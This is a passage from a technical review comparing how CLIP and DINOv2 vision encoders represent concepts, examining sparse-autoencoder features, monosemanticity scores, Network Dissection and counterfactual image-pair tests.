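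Stevens and colleagues judged the two Brazil features on different evidence. They tested the CLIP feature on pictures chosen to represent Brazil and its neighbours. The DINOv2 feature was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but they rejected it because of its top images in ImageNet. The figure shows no such images for the CLIP feature. ImageNet sorts its photographs by object and has no category for countries, so it would be useful to know which of them activate CLIP's Brazil feature most strongly. For accidents, they do show two ImageNet examples for each encoder.

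### Problems with a one-way search

Stevens and colleagues start from CLIP features that caught their attention and look for partners in DINOv2. This kind of search will find unmatched features whenever the two dictionaries differ, whichever encoder is more abstract. If each SAE had 100 features, 60 of which had a partner in the other, a researcher starting from either encoder would find 40 features that the other seems to lack. The February 2025 version of the paper reports no search starting from DINOv2 and no count of abstract features in either SAE, although it describes one model "consistently learning more abstract features than another" as a pattern that the method can reveal. Four named features out of 24,576 can establish that CLIP has some abstract features, but they are little evidence of how common such features are.

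If the partners were found by ranking features by their total strength, the ranking also favored features that are strongly active on the highlighted patches, even if they are just as active on everything else. If a lamp feature has strength 2 on each of three Brazilian patches and a Brazil feature has strength 1, the lamp feature ranks higher, with a total of 6 against 3. A better test would measure how often a random Brazilian picture activates each DINOv2 feature more than a random picture from elsewhere does. With 24,576 features to choose from, some would do well on a handful of pictures by luck, so researchers would have to check the top feature on new pictures.

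Even a thorough search could miss a concept that the encoder represents. For example, OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a post that accompanied the work of Goh and colleagues, reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and can sometimes identify the neighbourhood. But the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not seem to break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along some other direction or in a more complicated shape. Goh and colleagues also note that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons.

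DINOv2 could represent accidents in a similar way, through separate features for crumpled metal, smoke and the jagged shapes of cartoon collisions. Researchers could test this by training a linear classifier on DINOv2's activations to tell accidents from other scenes, then trying it on picture styles absent from its training data. If the classifier succeeded, the claim that DINOv2 lacks the concept would be wrong. DINOv2 might still have no single feature that a person would call "accident", and nameability depends on whether it has such a feature.

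Training the SAEs with another random seed might also change the result, because many of CLIP's features had no close match in the second dictionary that Colin and colleagues trained. A second CLIP dictionary might not contain the Brazil feature, and a second DINOv2 dictionary might contain a feature that was missing from the first. Both SAEs are public in osunlp's *SAE-V* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so other researchers can at least repeat the search in both directions on the same dictionaries.

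The training images may also explain some of the difference. National flags, football shirts and cartoons of car crashes may be rarer among the images selected for DINOv2 than among CLIP's captioned images. Goh and colleagues thought that whether CLIP develops a neuron dedicated to a person depends partly on how often that person appears in the training data, and the same may well hold for countries. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by training CLIP and DINO on the same images, but they compared whole embeddings rather than individual features.

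Stevens and colleagues' own experiments on DINOv2 also complicate the contrast. To check that a feature does what its name suggests, they lower its strength, rebuild the activation, pass it through the rest of the encoder and see how the output changes. They add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature differs. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, a program that labels each part of an image relabeled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other patches mostly unchanged. They found DINOv2 features for paintings, toilets, beds and cars in the same way, and suppressing the car feature also removed a van.

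These features are easy to name: "toilet" is as good a name as "Brazil", and probably more precise. They have also passed a causal test that the paper does not report for the Brazil and accident features. So the examples are much better evidence of a difference in abstraction than of a difference in how easily the features can be named.

### Rich features without text

Other researchers have studied DINOv2's features directly, without looking for copies of CLIP's. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses an SAE-style dictionary to study which concepts different tasks use. Classification relies on "Elsewhere" detectors, which are active on the parts of an image outside the object. Segmentation, the task of dividing an image into regions, relies on boundary concepts. Depth estimation uses three families of cues available in a single image. Some other concepts appear only on particular tokens, such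 as registers, which are extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. These concepts capture properties of the whole scene, including illumination and motion blur.

Stevens and colleagues call a feature abstract when it responds to a subject regardless of style. A motion-blur feature does the reverse, responding to both a blurred dog and a blurred car despite their different shapes, colours and categories. People can name such a feature easily, but a search that begins with countries and accidents would never find it. Captions seldom mention blur or lighting, so a search from DINOv2 to CLIP might well show that features for them have no counterpart in CLIP, though nobody in these studies has tried this.

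*Into the Rabbit Hull* also questions whether concepts are directions in the first place. In a transformer, each attention head produces a weighted average of a set of vectors, and the outputs of the heads are added together. A token's activation then has the form

$$x=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\alpha_{h,i}\,v_{h,i},\qquad \alpha_{h,i}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_{h,i}=1 \text{ for each head } h.$$

The possible averages for a single head fill a convex shape whose corners are among the vectors $v_{h,i}$. Adding one point from each head's shape, in every possible combination, gives a Minkowski sum. On this view, a patch of a rabbit's fur might be close to the "rabbit" corner among animals, the "brown" corner among colours and the "fluffy" corner among textures. A concept is then a region near some corner, and moving far enough in one direction leaves that region. For an SAE feature, by contrast, a larger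 value along its direction means more of the same concept. If the proposal is right, an SAE may divide one region among several features, and the absence of a single matching feature is even weaker evidence that the encoder lacks the concept. The paper reports some signs of this geometry in DINOv2, but presents it as a proposal.

Two other sources suggest that DINOv2 represents many things that words can describe. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on DINOv2 produced interpretable features, which also helped classify images unlike those in the training data. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a post about the study of the same name, notes that researchers can align DINOv2's embeddings with language after training and use them to classify images by category names. This alignment would be unlikely to work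 unless the encoder had already separated many of the categories that people have words for. This doesn't show that each category has its own feature, and neither source compares DINOv2's share of nameable features with CLIP's.

A more even-handed way to compare encoders is to train one SAE on several of them at once, as *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes. The method represents an image by a single list of feature strengths $Z$, which has to reconstruct the activations of every encoder $j$ through a separate dictionary $D^{(j)}$:

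$$\hat{A}^{(j)}=Z\,D^{(j)}.$$

Feature number 500 then refers to the same entry of $Z$ in every encoder, so there is no need to search for a match. One could check how much each feature helps to reconstruct each encoder's activations. A Brazil feature that matters for CLIP and contributes almost nothing for DINOv2 would be better evidence of a difference than a failed search, and the same check would find features that matter only for DINOv2. However, a feature that helps to reconstruct several encoders' activations lowers the total error more than one that helps with a single encoder, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to favour shared features. The method could therefore miss some of the features that text adds, while a search that starts from CLIP's most striking features is likely to exaggerate them.

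## Scores of how alike the images that activate a feature are

Researchers can inspect a few dozen features by eye, and they tend to publish the striking ones. A program can score every feature in a dictionary of thousands, which could show whether an encoder's typical features are good. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) uses a second vision encoder to measure how alike the images that activate a feature are. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, and several recent studies of vision SAEs use it.

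### The MonoSemanticity score

The program starts with a large, varied set of images, such as the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. It runs each image $x_n$ through a reference encoder $E$, usually DINOv2, and computes the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of embeddings. This is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The program then records how active the feature is on each image and rescales these values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the feature's score is

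$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m},\qquad s_{nm}=\frac{E(x_n)\cdot E(x_m)}{\lVert E(x_n)\rVert\,\lVert E(x_m)\rVert}.$$

This is an average similarity over all pairs of images, in which a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly. (An earlier version of the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, which would give any rare feature a score near zero, however alike its images were.)

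Suppose there are four images, and a feature has strength 1 on one parrot, 0.8 on another, 0.1 on a ruler and 0 on a phone. The reference encoder gives the two parrots a similarity of 0.7 and every other pair 0.05. The pair of parrots has weight 0.8, and the two parrot-ruler pairs have weights 0.1 and 0.08, so MS = (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.05) / 0.98 ≈ 0.58. A feature with strength 1 on the ruler and the phone and 0 on both parrots would score 0.05.

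To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one neuron or SAE feature, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The 71 participants judged 1,000 pairs of grids, and the majority of three answers decided each pair. They picked the grid with the higher MS 82.8% of the time, with each size of difference in MS weighted equally. Agreement rose from 56.6%, little better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

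MS matches people's judgments of how alike a feature's top images are, provided the difference in MS between features is large. But all the neurons and features in the study came from CLIP, SigLIP or SAEs trained on them, so it doesn't test whether the match holds for an encoder trained without text. People also judged only whether the images were alike, and didn't have to name what they had in common.

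### Why plain neurons score so low

Pach and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE on CLIP's activations. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of images, instead of a fixed number for each image. Matryoshka SAEs also require smaller, nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. With DINOv2 as the reference encoder, the best neuron in each of five CLIP layers scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the size of the dictionary. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored higher than the neurons did. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself helps separate concepts.

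The gain is probably partly real, but much of its size comes from how MS treats neurons. A neuron in these layers takes both positive and negative values, and most images fall in the middle. After rescaling, an image that hardly affects the neuron has a weight of perhaps 0.5, and such images vastly outnumber those that activate it most strongly. The neuron's MS is therefore close to the average similarity of all images, whatever its top images show. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so those images don't count toward its score.

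The published figures fit this explanation. The neurons' average was 0.0135 in all five layers, and the standard deviation across neurons was never more than 0.0004. If the score measured how coherent each neuron is, one would expect more variation. Sparsity can also make features look more selective without a learned dictionary. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared SAE features with raw dimensions in embeddings of satellite images by counting how many of 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water or cropland, each aligned with. In one set of embeddings, 88% of the SAE features aligned with at most one group, and most with none, while the median raw dimension aligned with 12. But features from an SAE whose dictionary directions stayed random throughout training also aligned with far fewer groups than the raw dimensions did.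 *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested scores on ordinary photographs, and MS was among those that failed to separate trained from untrained SAEs reliably.

### The best features with and without text

Pach and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs on three other encoders. One, a version of WebSSL, learned without text by filling in hidden parts of images. Another, AIMv2, learned to predict both image patches and text. They used DINOv2 as the reference encoder throughout, so the scores are at least on the same scale.

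| Encoder | Text in training | Best neuron | Best SAE feature, dictionary as wide as the layer | Best SAE feature, four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSSL | No | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | Yes | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| SigLIP | Yes | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| AIMv2 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

WebSSL has the highest score in the last column, so an encoder doesn't need text to have some features whose images are very alike. But it leads the others by 0.03 to 0.07, and people's judgments barely matched MS for differences that small.

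The best feature's score is also a poor guide to the scores of the other features in a dictionary. In CLIP's last layer, enlarging the Matryoshka dictionary from 4 to 64 times the layer's width raised the best score from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered the average from 0.23 to 0.13. A larger dictionary has more chances to include one extreme feature, which may be active on only a handful of nearly identical pictures. Comparing the encoders properly would require the average or the whole distribution of scores for each.

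Using DINOv2 as the reference encoder may also affect the MS. If DINOv2's similarity scores mostly reflect appearance, an abstract feature such as CLIP's Brazil feature gets a low MS, whereas a reference encoder trained on captions might produce a high one. Either choice of encoder therefore biases the comparison between the two hypotheses about text.

### What a random feature scores

The scale of MS also depends on the reference encoder. Many encoders are anisotropic: their embeddings tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated images score as similar. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured this on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. The mean cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (a model that connects an image encoder to a language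 model) and 0.07 for DINOv3 (the successor of DINOv2).

Each embedding is the sum of the average embedding $\mu$, which all images share, and a part specific to that image. If the embeddings have length one, the mean similarity of two randomly chosen images is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The shared part therefore has a length of about 0.72 for CLIP and 0.26 for DINOv3. It raises the similarity of every pair but doesn't help distinguish one image from another.

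Now suppose that a feature has strength 1 on 100 images picked at random and 0 on all others. No concept unites these images. They form 4,950 pairs, all with weight 1, and MS is the average similarity of those pairs. Since the images are a random sample, this is close to the average for the whole collection:

$$\mathrm{MS}_{\text{random}}\approx\bar{s}=\begin{cases}0.52 & \text{with CLIP as the reference encoder,}\\ 0.07 & \text{with DINOv3.}\end{cases}$$

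A meaningless feature can score 0.52 with CLIP as the reference encoder but 0.07 with DINOv3. A CLIP feature that scores 0.55 with CLIP is therefore barely better than random, while a DINOv3 feature that scores 0.40 with DINOv3 is well above the baseline.

A simple correction is to divide a score's rise above the random level by the distance from that level to the maximum of 1, which gives $(\mathrm{MS}-\bar s)/(1-\bar s)$. The two features in this example would then score 0.06 and 0.35. If we apply the same correction to Pach and colleagues' averages for CLIP's last layer, treating the neurons' score as the random level, the reference encoders agree much more closely.

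| Reference encoder | Average neuron | Average SAE feature | Corrected SAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Both rows cover the same neurons and the same features, which come from a Matryoshka SAE four times as wide as the layer. Most of the 0.62 in the second row comes from CLIP's geometry.

The correction is only rough, because the baseline also differs between images. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) defines an embedding's conformity as its mean cosine similarity to all the others, and finds that unusual captions have lower conformity than ordinary ones. If the same is true of images, a feature active on random ordinary photographs will score higher than one active on random strange ones. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) also warns that cosine similarity alone can't fully capture how images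 relate in meaning, because some regions of CLIP's space are much denser than others.

The problem becomes serious when researchers use each encoder as the reference for scoring its own features. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for SAEs on two encoders trained without text, DINOv2 and the video encoder VideoMAE. The average MS was 0.32–0.37 for DINOv2 and 0.97 for VideoMAE. When they used CLIP as the reference for both, every SAE scored 0.67 or 0.68. Text supervision therefore can't explain the nearly threefold gap in the first set of scores. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that scores from an encoder's own space are comparable within that encoder but not between encoders.

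They also take the second result to mean that the two encoders' features are equally monosemantic. That conclusion seems too strong without knowing what random video clips score. The clips came from a collection of videos of people handling objects, so they may be fairly similar to one another in CLIP's space. If random clips scored 0.65, for example, both sets of features could be scoring close to chance, which would leave little room for a difference to show.

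### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs no reference encoder. They named it after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two things in terms of the features they share and the features only one has. The score uses the SAE's own features for this comparison, and a feature's score depends on which other features are active on the same images.

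1. The program counts a feature as active on an image if its strength there exceeds its average strength on the SAE's training images. Each image $n$ now has a set $B_n$ of active features.
2. For the feature to be scored, the program collects all the test images on which it is active, and draws up to 1,000 random pairs from them.
3. For each pair, it computes the overlap of the two sets of active features,

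$$T(B_n,B_m)=\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cap B_m|+\alpha\,|B_n\setminus B_m|+\beta\,|B_m\setminus B_n|},$$

where the last two terms count the features that are active on only one of the images. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes $T$ the number of shared features divided by the number active on either image.

4. The feature's score is the average of $T$ over the pairs.

For example, a "wing" feature might be active on two bird photographs. One also activates features for beaks, feathers and sky, and the other also activates features for beaks, feathers and branches. The photographs share three of the five features active on either, so $T$ is 0.6. A feature for phones and rulers might be active on an image of a phone in someone's hand and an image of a ruler beside a pencil. If each image also activates three features that the other doesn't, the images share one of seven features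 and $T$ is 0.14.

Using this score assumes that a concept tends to appear in a consistent context. That is reasonable for wings, which usually appear with the rest of a bird, but less so for concepts that appear in many settings, such as accidents, which CLIP recognises in both photographs and cartoons. A feature for accidents could be perfectly monosemantic and still get a low score because its images have little else in common.

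Filus and Pokuciński trained SAEs on DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2 in 18 configurations each: two types of SAE (TopK and BatchTopK), three levels of sparsity (K = 10, 32 or 64) and three dictionary sizes (2, 4 or 8 times the encoder's width). When they computed MS with each encoder as its own reference, CLIP ranked first in all 18 configurations, as one would expect from its anisotropy alone. By the Tversky score, CLIP ranked first in 13 and BLIP2 in 5, and the gaps between the encoders were notably smaller.

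MS and the Tversky score agreed best on DINOv3, where anisotropy distorts MS least. Their rank correlation across features was above 0.75 in 16 of DINOv3's 18 SAEs, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Where they disagreed, the Tversky score sometimes looked more sensible. For example, one DINOv3 feature that was active on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had an MS of about 0.3 but a Tversky score of 0.05.

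Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether SAEs with higher scores have features that matter more for recognising a category. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's features, deleted the features with the largest weights for a category, and measured how far accuracy on that category fell. With four features deleted, the correlation between an SAE's average score and the fall in accuracy was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for MS among the CLIP SAEs, and 0.88 and 0.89 among the DINOv3 SAEs. Each correlation compares SAEs trained on the same encoder, so the results support using the Tversky score to choose between such SAEs but don't establish that it is a fair way to compare CLIP with DINOv3.

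### Whether text explains CLIP's lead

In the Tversky results, an encoder trained with text came first in all 18 configurations. This is weaker evidence for the text hypothesis than 18 independent tests would be, because the configurations reuse the same three encoders and the same photographs. Whatever favours CLIP in one configuration is likely to favour it in the others. Two of the three encoders were also trained with text, so one of them would come first two times out of three even if text made no difference.

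The encoders differ in architecture and in how they summarise an image, as well as in text supervision. The DINOv3 model is ConvNeXt-tiny, a small convolutional network, and its image vector is an average over all positions. The CLIP model is a ViT-B/32, a larger vision transformer, and its image vector comes from the class token. Averaging weights the background by its area, whereas CLIP's class token was trained to carry information that helps match the image to its caption, which is often information about the main object. Two photographs of the same kind of bird in different places might therefore share more features in CLIP than in DINOv3 simply because of how each encoder summarises an image. A fairer comparison would use a DINOv3 transformer of the same size and take the class token from both.

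The SAEs didn't work equally well on the three encoders either. At K = 64, they captured 89–90% of the variance in CLIP's activations and 72–77% in DINOv3's. The dictionaries also differ in size because the encoders' vectors do, with 512 coordinates for CLIP, 768 for DINOv3 and 1,408 for BLIP2. Dictionary size can affect the Tversky score because images share some features by chance. Suppose that every image activates 64 features, and that two images share one feature and otherwise overlap only by chance. In a dictionary of 1,024 features, twice CLIP's width, they would share about 3.9 others, for a score of about 0.040. In one of 1,536, twice DINOv3's width, they would share about 2.6 others, for a score of about 0.029. Real features are not spread so evenly, but the difference may not be negligible, since one of the DINOv3 SAEs had an average score of 0.084.

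Dictionary size can't fully explain the rankings, since BLIP2 has the largest dictionaries and still came first in five configurations. Researchers could deal with the problem by shuffling each feature's activations across images, recomputing the score, and subtracting the result from the original score.

The photographs may also favour CLIP, since they come from object categories and Liu and colleagues found that CLIP groups images by object type more than DINO does. The encoders' ranking might be different for paintings or textures. The comparison also lacks a label-supervised encoder, so it can't separate the effect of language from that of human categories in general.

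Even if CLIP scored higher in a fair comparison, this would be evidence that its features are more monosemantic, not that people can name them. A feature for photographs taken at night is easy to name, but it may get a low Tversky score because it is active on streets, forests and concerts, which share few other features. Conversely, a feature that is active on an odd mixture of tail and twig might get a high score because it always appears in similar pictures of birds, although nobody could say what it stands for. MS has the same limitation, which may be why it didn't correlate with the description score that Chiaburu and colleagues used.

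## Matching neurons and SAE features to concepts labelled by people

If people have labelled images with concepts, a program can look for the concept that best fits each neuron or SAE feature. Each match gives the neuron or feature a name, which a high MS or Tversky score does not, and researchers can run the same test on different encoders.

### How Network Dissection works

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined five existing collections of labelled photographs into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

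In the convolutional networks that Bau and colleagues studied, a neuron has a separate value at each position in the image. The method measures how well these values mark where each concept appears.

1. A program runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's activation at every position.
2. It sets a threshold for the neuron so that only 0.5% of these activations exceed it.
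3. It enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels that reach the threshold. For neuron $k$ and image $x$, the marked area is $M_k(x)$.
4. It compares this with $L_c(x)$, the area labelled as concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers, each summed over the images:

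$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

5. If the neuron's best score exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector of that concept.
6. The result for the whole layer is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, known as the number of unique detectors.

Suppose the neuron for phones and rulers marks 5,000 pixels across the collection, half of them on phones and half on rulers, and people have labelled 6,000 pixels as rulers. The overlap is 2,500 pixels, so the score is

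$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{2{,}500}{5{,}000+6{,}000-2{,}500}\approx 0.29.$$

The neuron easily qualifies as a ruler detector, although half of its marked area is on phones. It would still qualify if only 424 of its 5,000 marked pixels, about 8%, were on rulers.

The cut-off also rules out very common concepts. The marked area is about 0.5% of all pixels, so a colour that covers more than 12.5% of them can't score above 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, even if every marked pixel has that colour. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

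They also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the names given to neurons in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which had been trained to classify scenes. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 neurons had a human-written description that people could confirm. For these neurons, people accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the names written by other people. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, reports results by type of concept. People accepted 75% of the method's names for object neurons but only 39% for texture neurons, so a count of texture detectors is less trustworthy than a count of object detectors.

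### Rotating the axes

Counting detectors among neurons makes sense only if neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. Bau and colleagues tested this on the same layer by applying a random rotation to its 256-dimensional space, so that each new direction was a mixture of the original neurons. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

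The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the network's upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations, and accuracy was almost the same (51.7% and 51.9%). The network can therefore lose four fifths of its detectors and remain just as capable.

Unlike this AlexNet layer, the residual stream of a vision transformer doesn't favor neurons that line up with concepts, so a low count of detectors there could be due only to the choice of axes. This is one reason to match SAE features instead of neurons.

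### Texture detectors and object detectors

Bau and colleagues compared AlexNets trained with labels to ten self-supervised AlexNets, which learned without labels from tasks such as rearranging the pieces of a cut-up photograph, putting video frames in order and colouring black-and-white pictures. Many neurons in the self-supervised networks detected textures, but relatively few detected objects. The label-supervised network trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, had the most unique detectors.

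Bau and colleagues suggest that neurons come to represent whatever the training task requires. The network that learned to colour pictures had almost no colour detectors, since it had only seen greyscale pictures. The one that learned to predict sounds from video frames had some detectors for people and cars, which make recognisable noises.

The contrast is real for these networks, but their training tasks are much older than DINO. In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) used a more recent kind of self-supervision and trained every network with the same architecture, ResNet-50, on the same ImageNet photographs. Without labels, their method trains a network to give similar vectors to two distorted versions of one photograph and different vectors to other photographs. With labels, it also pulls together the vectors of photographs in the same category. They trained networks with 0%, 10%,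 30%, 60% and 100% of the labels and compared them with an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

The network trained without labels had more detectors (neurons that matched some concept) in its last convolutional layer than the classifier did. As Dai and colleagues added labels, the number of detectors grew, but the number of unique detectors, which counts the distinct concepts matched, showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. Even with all the labels, their method produced more detectors than the classifier, so the choice of loss also mattered.

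In an early example of language supervision, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, together with a language network, to caption photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. Many object detectors emerged, which they take as a sign that captions carry information about high-level concepts. But they report no network trained on the same photographs without captions, so the photographs themselves may explain part of the result. Among label-supervised networks, those trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects.

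Architecture also affects how many unique detectors a network has. Bau and colleagues found more in ResNet than in AlexNet, and widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons also produced many more. A fair comparison of CLIP with a self-supervised encoder would therefore need networks of the same design and width.

### Broden's concepts in CLIP

No published study appears to have run Network Dissection on both CLIP and a self-supervised encoder. The method does work on transformers. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies it to a ViT-B/16, along with *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which names neurons automatically.

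The closest study, *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023), compares CLIP with label-supervised encoders. It uses Broden's images and concepts but examines directions in the encoder's final output instead of single neurons. It gets these directions, which are perpendicular, from a standard decomposition of the matrix that turns the output into scores for the ImageNet categories. For CLIP, the rows of this matrix are the text encoder's vectors for the category names, and for a label-supervised encoder they are the classifier's learned vectors.

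For each concept, Crabbé and colleagues took equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked them by how far their vectors extend along a direction. They scored each ranking by average precision, which measures how consistently the images with the concept come first and is 1 for a perfect ranking. They counted a concept as encoded if at least one direction scored 0.9 or higher.

CLIP encoded more concepts than classifiers of the same architecture, but most were shared. For the ViT-B/16, 516 concepts appeared in OpenAI's CLIP, in a copy of it further trained on ImageNet labels, and in an ImageNet classifier, while 77 appeared only in the original CLIP. For the ResNet-50, 105 appeared only in CLIP.

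CLIP's larger and more varied training set could explain this lead, but Crabbé and colleagues also examined CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with the text that originally accompanied them online. Two of these models, one trained with the photographs' titles and the other with titles and descriptions, encoded a relatively high number of concepts. This is some of the better evidence for an effect of text, because varied photographs can't explain it. But the effect depends on the text. A third model, trained with titles, descriptions and the tags that people had attached to the photographs, encoded barely more concepts than the ResNet-50 classifier. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that the tags may be less diverse than the titles and descriptions.

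The models with more concepts still encoded several per direction on average. The average direction encoded 3 concepts in OpenAI's ResNet-50, 16 in a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B (a large public collection of captioned images), and 10.5 in the two ImageNet models with high concept counts. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that CLIP's directions are highly polysemantic.

That may be too harsh, because some of Broden's concepts are very similar. In both of OpenAI's ViT-B models, the direction that matters most for classification encodes "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated", which a person might well call a single concept, a surface broken up by a fine pattern. Some matches may also be accidental, since Broden includes concepts with as few as ten examples, and one of hundreds of directions may rank so few images well by chance. Running the same count on an untrained encoder would show how many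 concepts pass by chance.

### SAE features for birds and everyday objects

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, whose tests of MS were discussed earlier, used such a baseline and compared CLIP with DINOv2. They trained SAEs on both encoders' class tokens and matched the features to labels from two datasets. CUB is a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as "cone-shaped bill" and "striped breast", and COCO has 80 object categories. They used four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature), with dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096.

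The labels apply to whole images here, so the program only records whether a feature is active on each image. It then computes the feature's precision $P$, the share of its active images that have the attribute, and its recall $R$, the share of the images with the attribute on which it is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

When computed from the same counts, the F1 score and the IoU are related by $\mathrm{IoU}=F_1/(2-F_1)$, so Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 score of only 0.077.

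In one-to-one matching, each attribute gets the feature with the highest F1 score. This can miss an attribute that the SAE has divided among several features. *Net2Vec* (2018) had already studied how several neurons encode a concept together. To avoid missing such attributes, Klotz and colleagues match each attribute to a small group of features. They pick the feature that fits the attribute best, set aside the images that have the attribute and activate this feature, and then pick the feature that best fits the remaining images. They stop after three features, or earlier if another feature would not improve the group's F1 score. The group counts as active when any of its features is active.

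Suppose ten photographs show birds with striped breasts. Feature A is active on five of them and on no other photographs, and feature B is active on four of the other five and on one photograph of a bird without stripes.

| Match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Feature B alone | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| A and B as a group | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

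The features in a group should complement each other. In one Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP's vectors for COCO, the ten features with the best individual scores reached only 0.08 as a group, while a group of up to ten built step by step reached 0.34.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. This baseline rose steadily with dictionary size for both encoders.

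With the baseline subtracted, neither encoder was clearly better on birds. DINOv2's best scores were slightly higher than CLIP's with the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and lower with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. DINOv2's one-to-one scores stayed low at every dictionary size, and using groups raised its scores more than it raised CLIP's. On COCO, the two encoders had similar results, except that DINOv2's JumpReLU SAEs had almost no meaningful matches at the two smallest dictionary sizes.

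The low one-to-one scores on birds are the most relevant result for nameability. Someone looking through DINOv2's features one at a time would seldom find one that stands for a single attribute on the list, even if small groups of features fit the attributes well. This gives the text hypothesis some support, but only on birds. DINOv2's features may still be easy to name in other terms, such as species. If one feature is active on a species of sparrow and two others on species of thrush, the three together might fit "striped breast" well without any of them representing stripes.

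In CLIP, too, the SAEs isolated only part of what the encoder represents. For all four types of SAE, a linear classifier trained on the full vectors predicted the attributes much better than the matched features did.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

One can test whether a feature depends on the attribute itself by changing only that attribute in an image. Klotz and colleagues did this with Flux2, an image-generation model. For birds, the model changed one attribute in a photograph, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, using a second photograph as a guide. For COCO, it removed one kind of object from a scene. An image classifier checked the results, and people reviewed the doubtful ones. People also checked every COCO pair in the final set, which has 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

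If the matched features represent the attributes, the group for "spotted breast" should switch on after the edit and the group for "plain breast" should switch off. For each group, the program records +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes, and averages over all pairs. The score, called TAPAScore, is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

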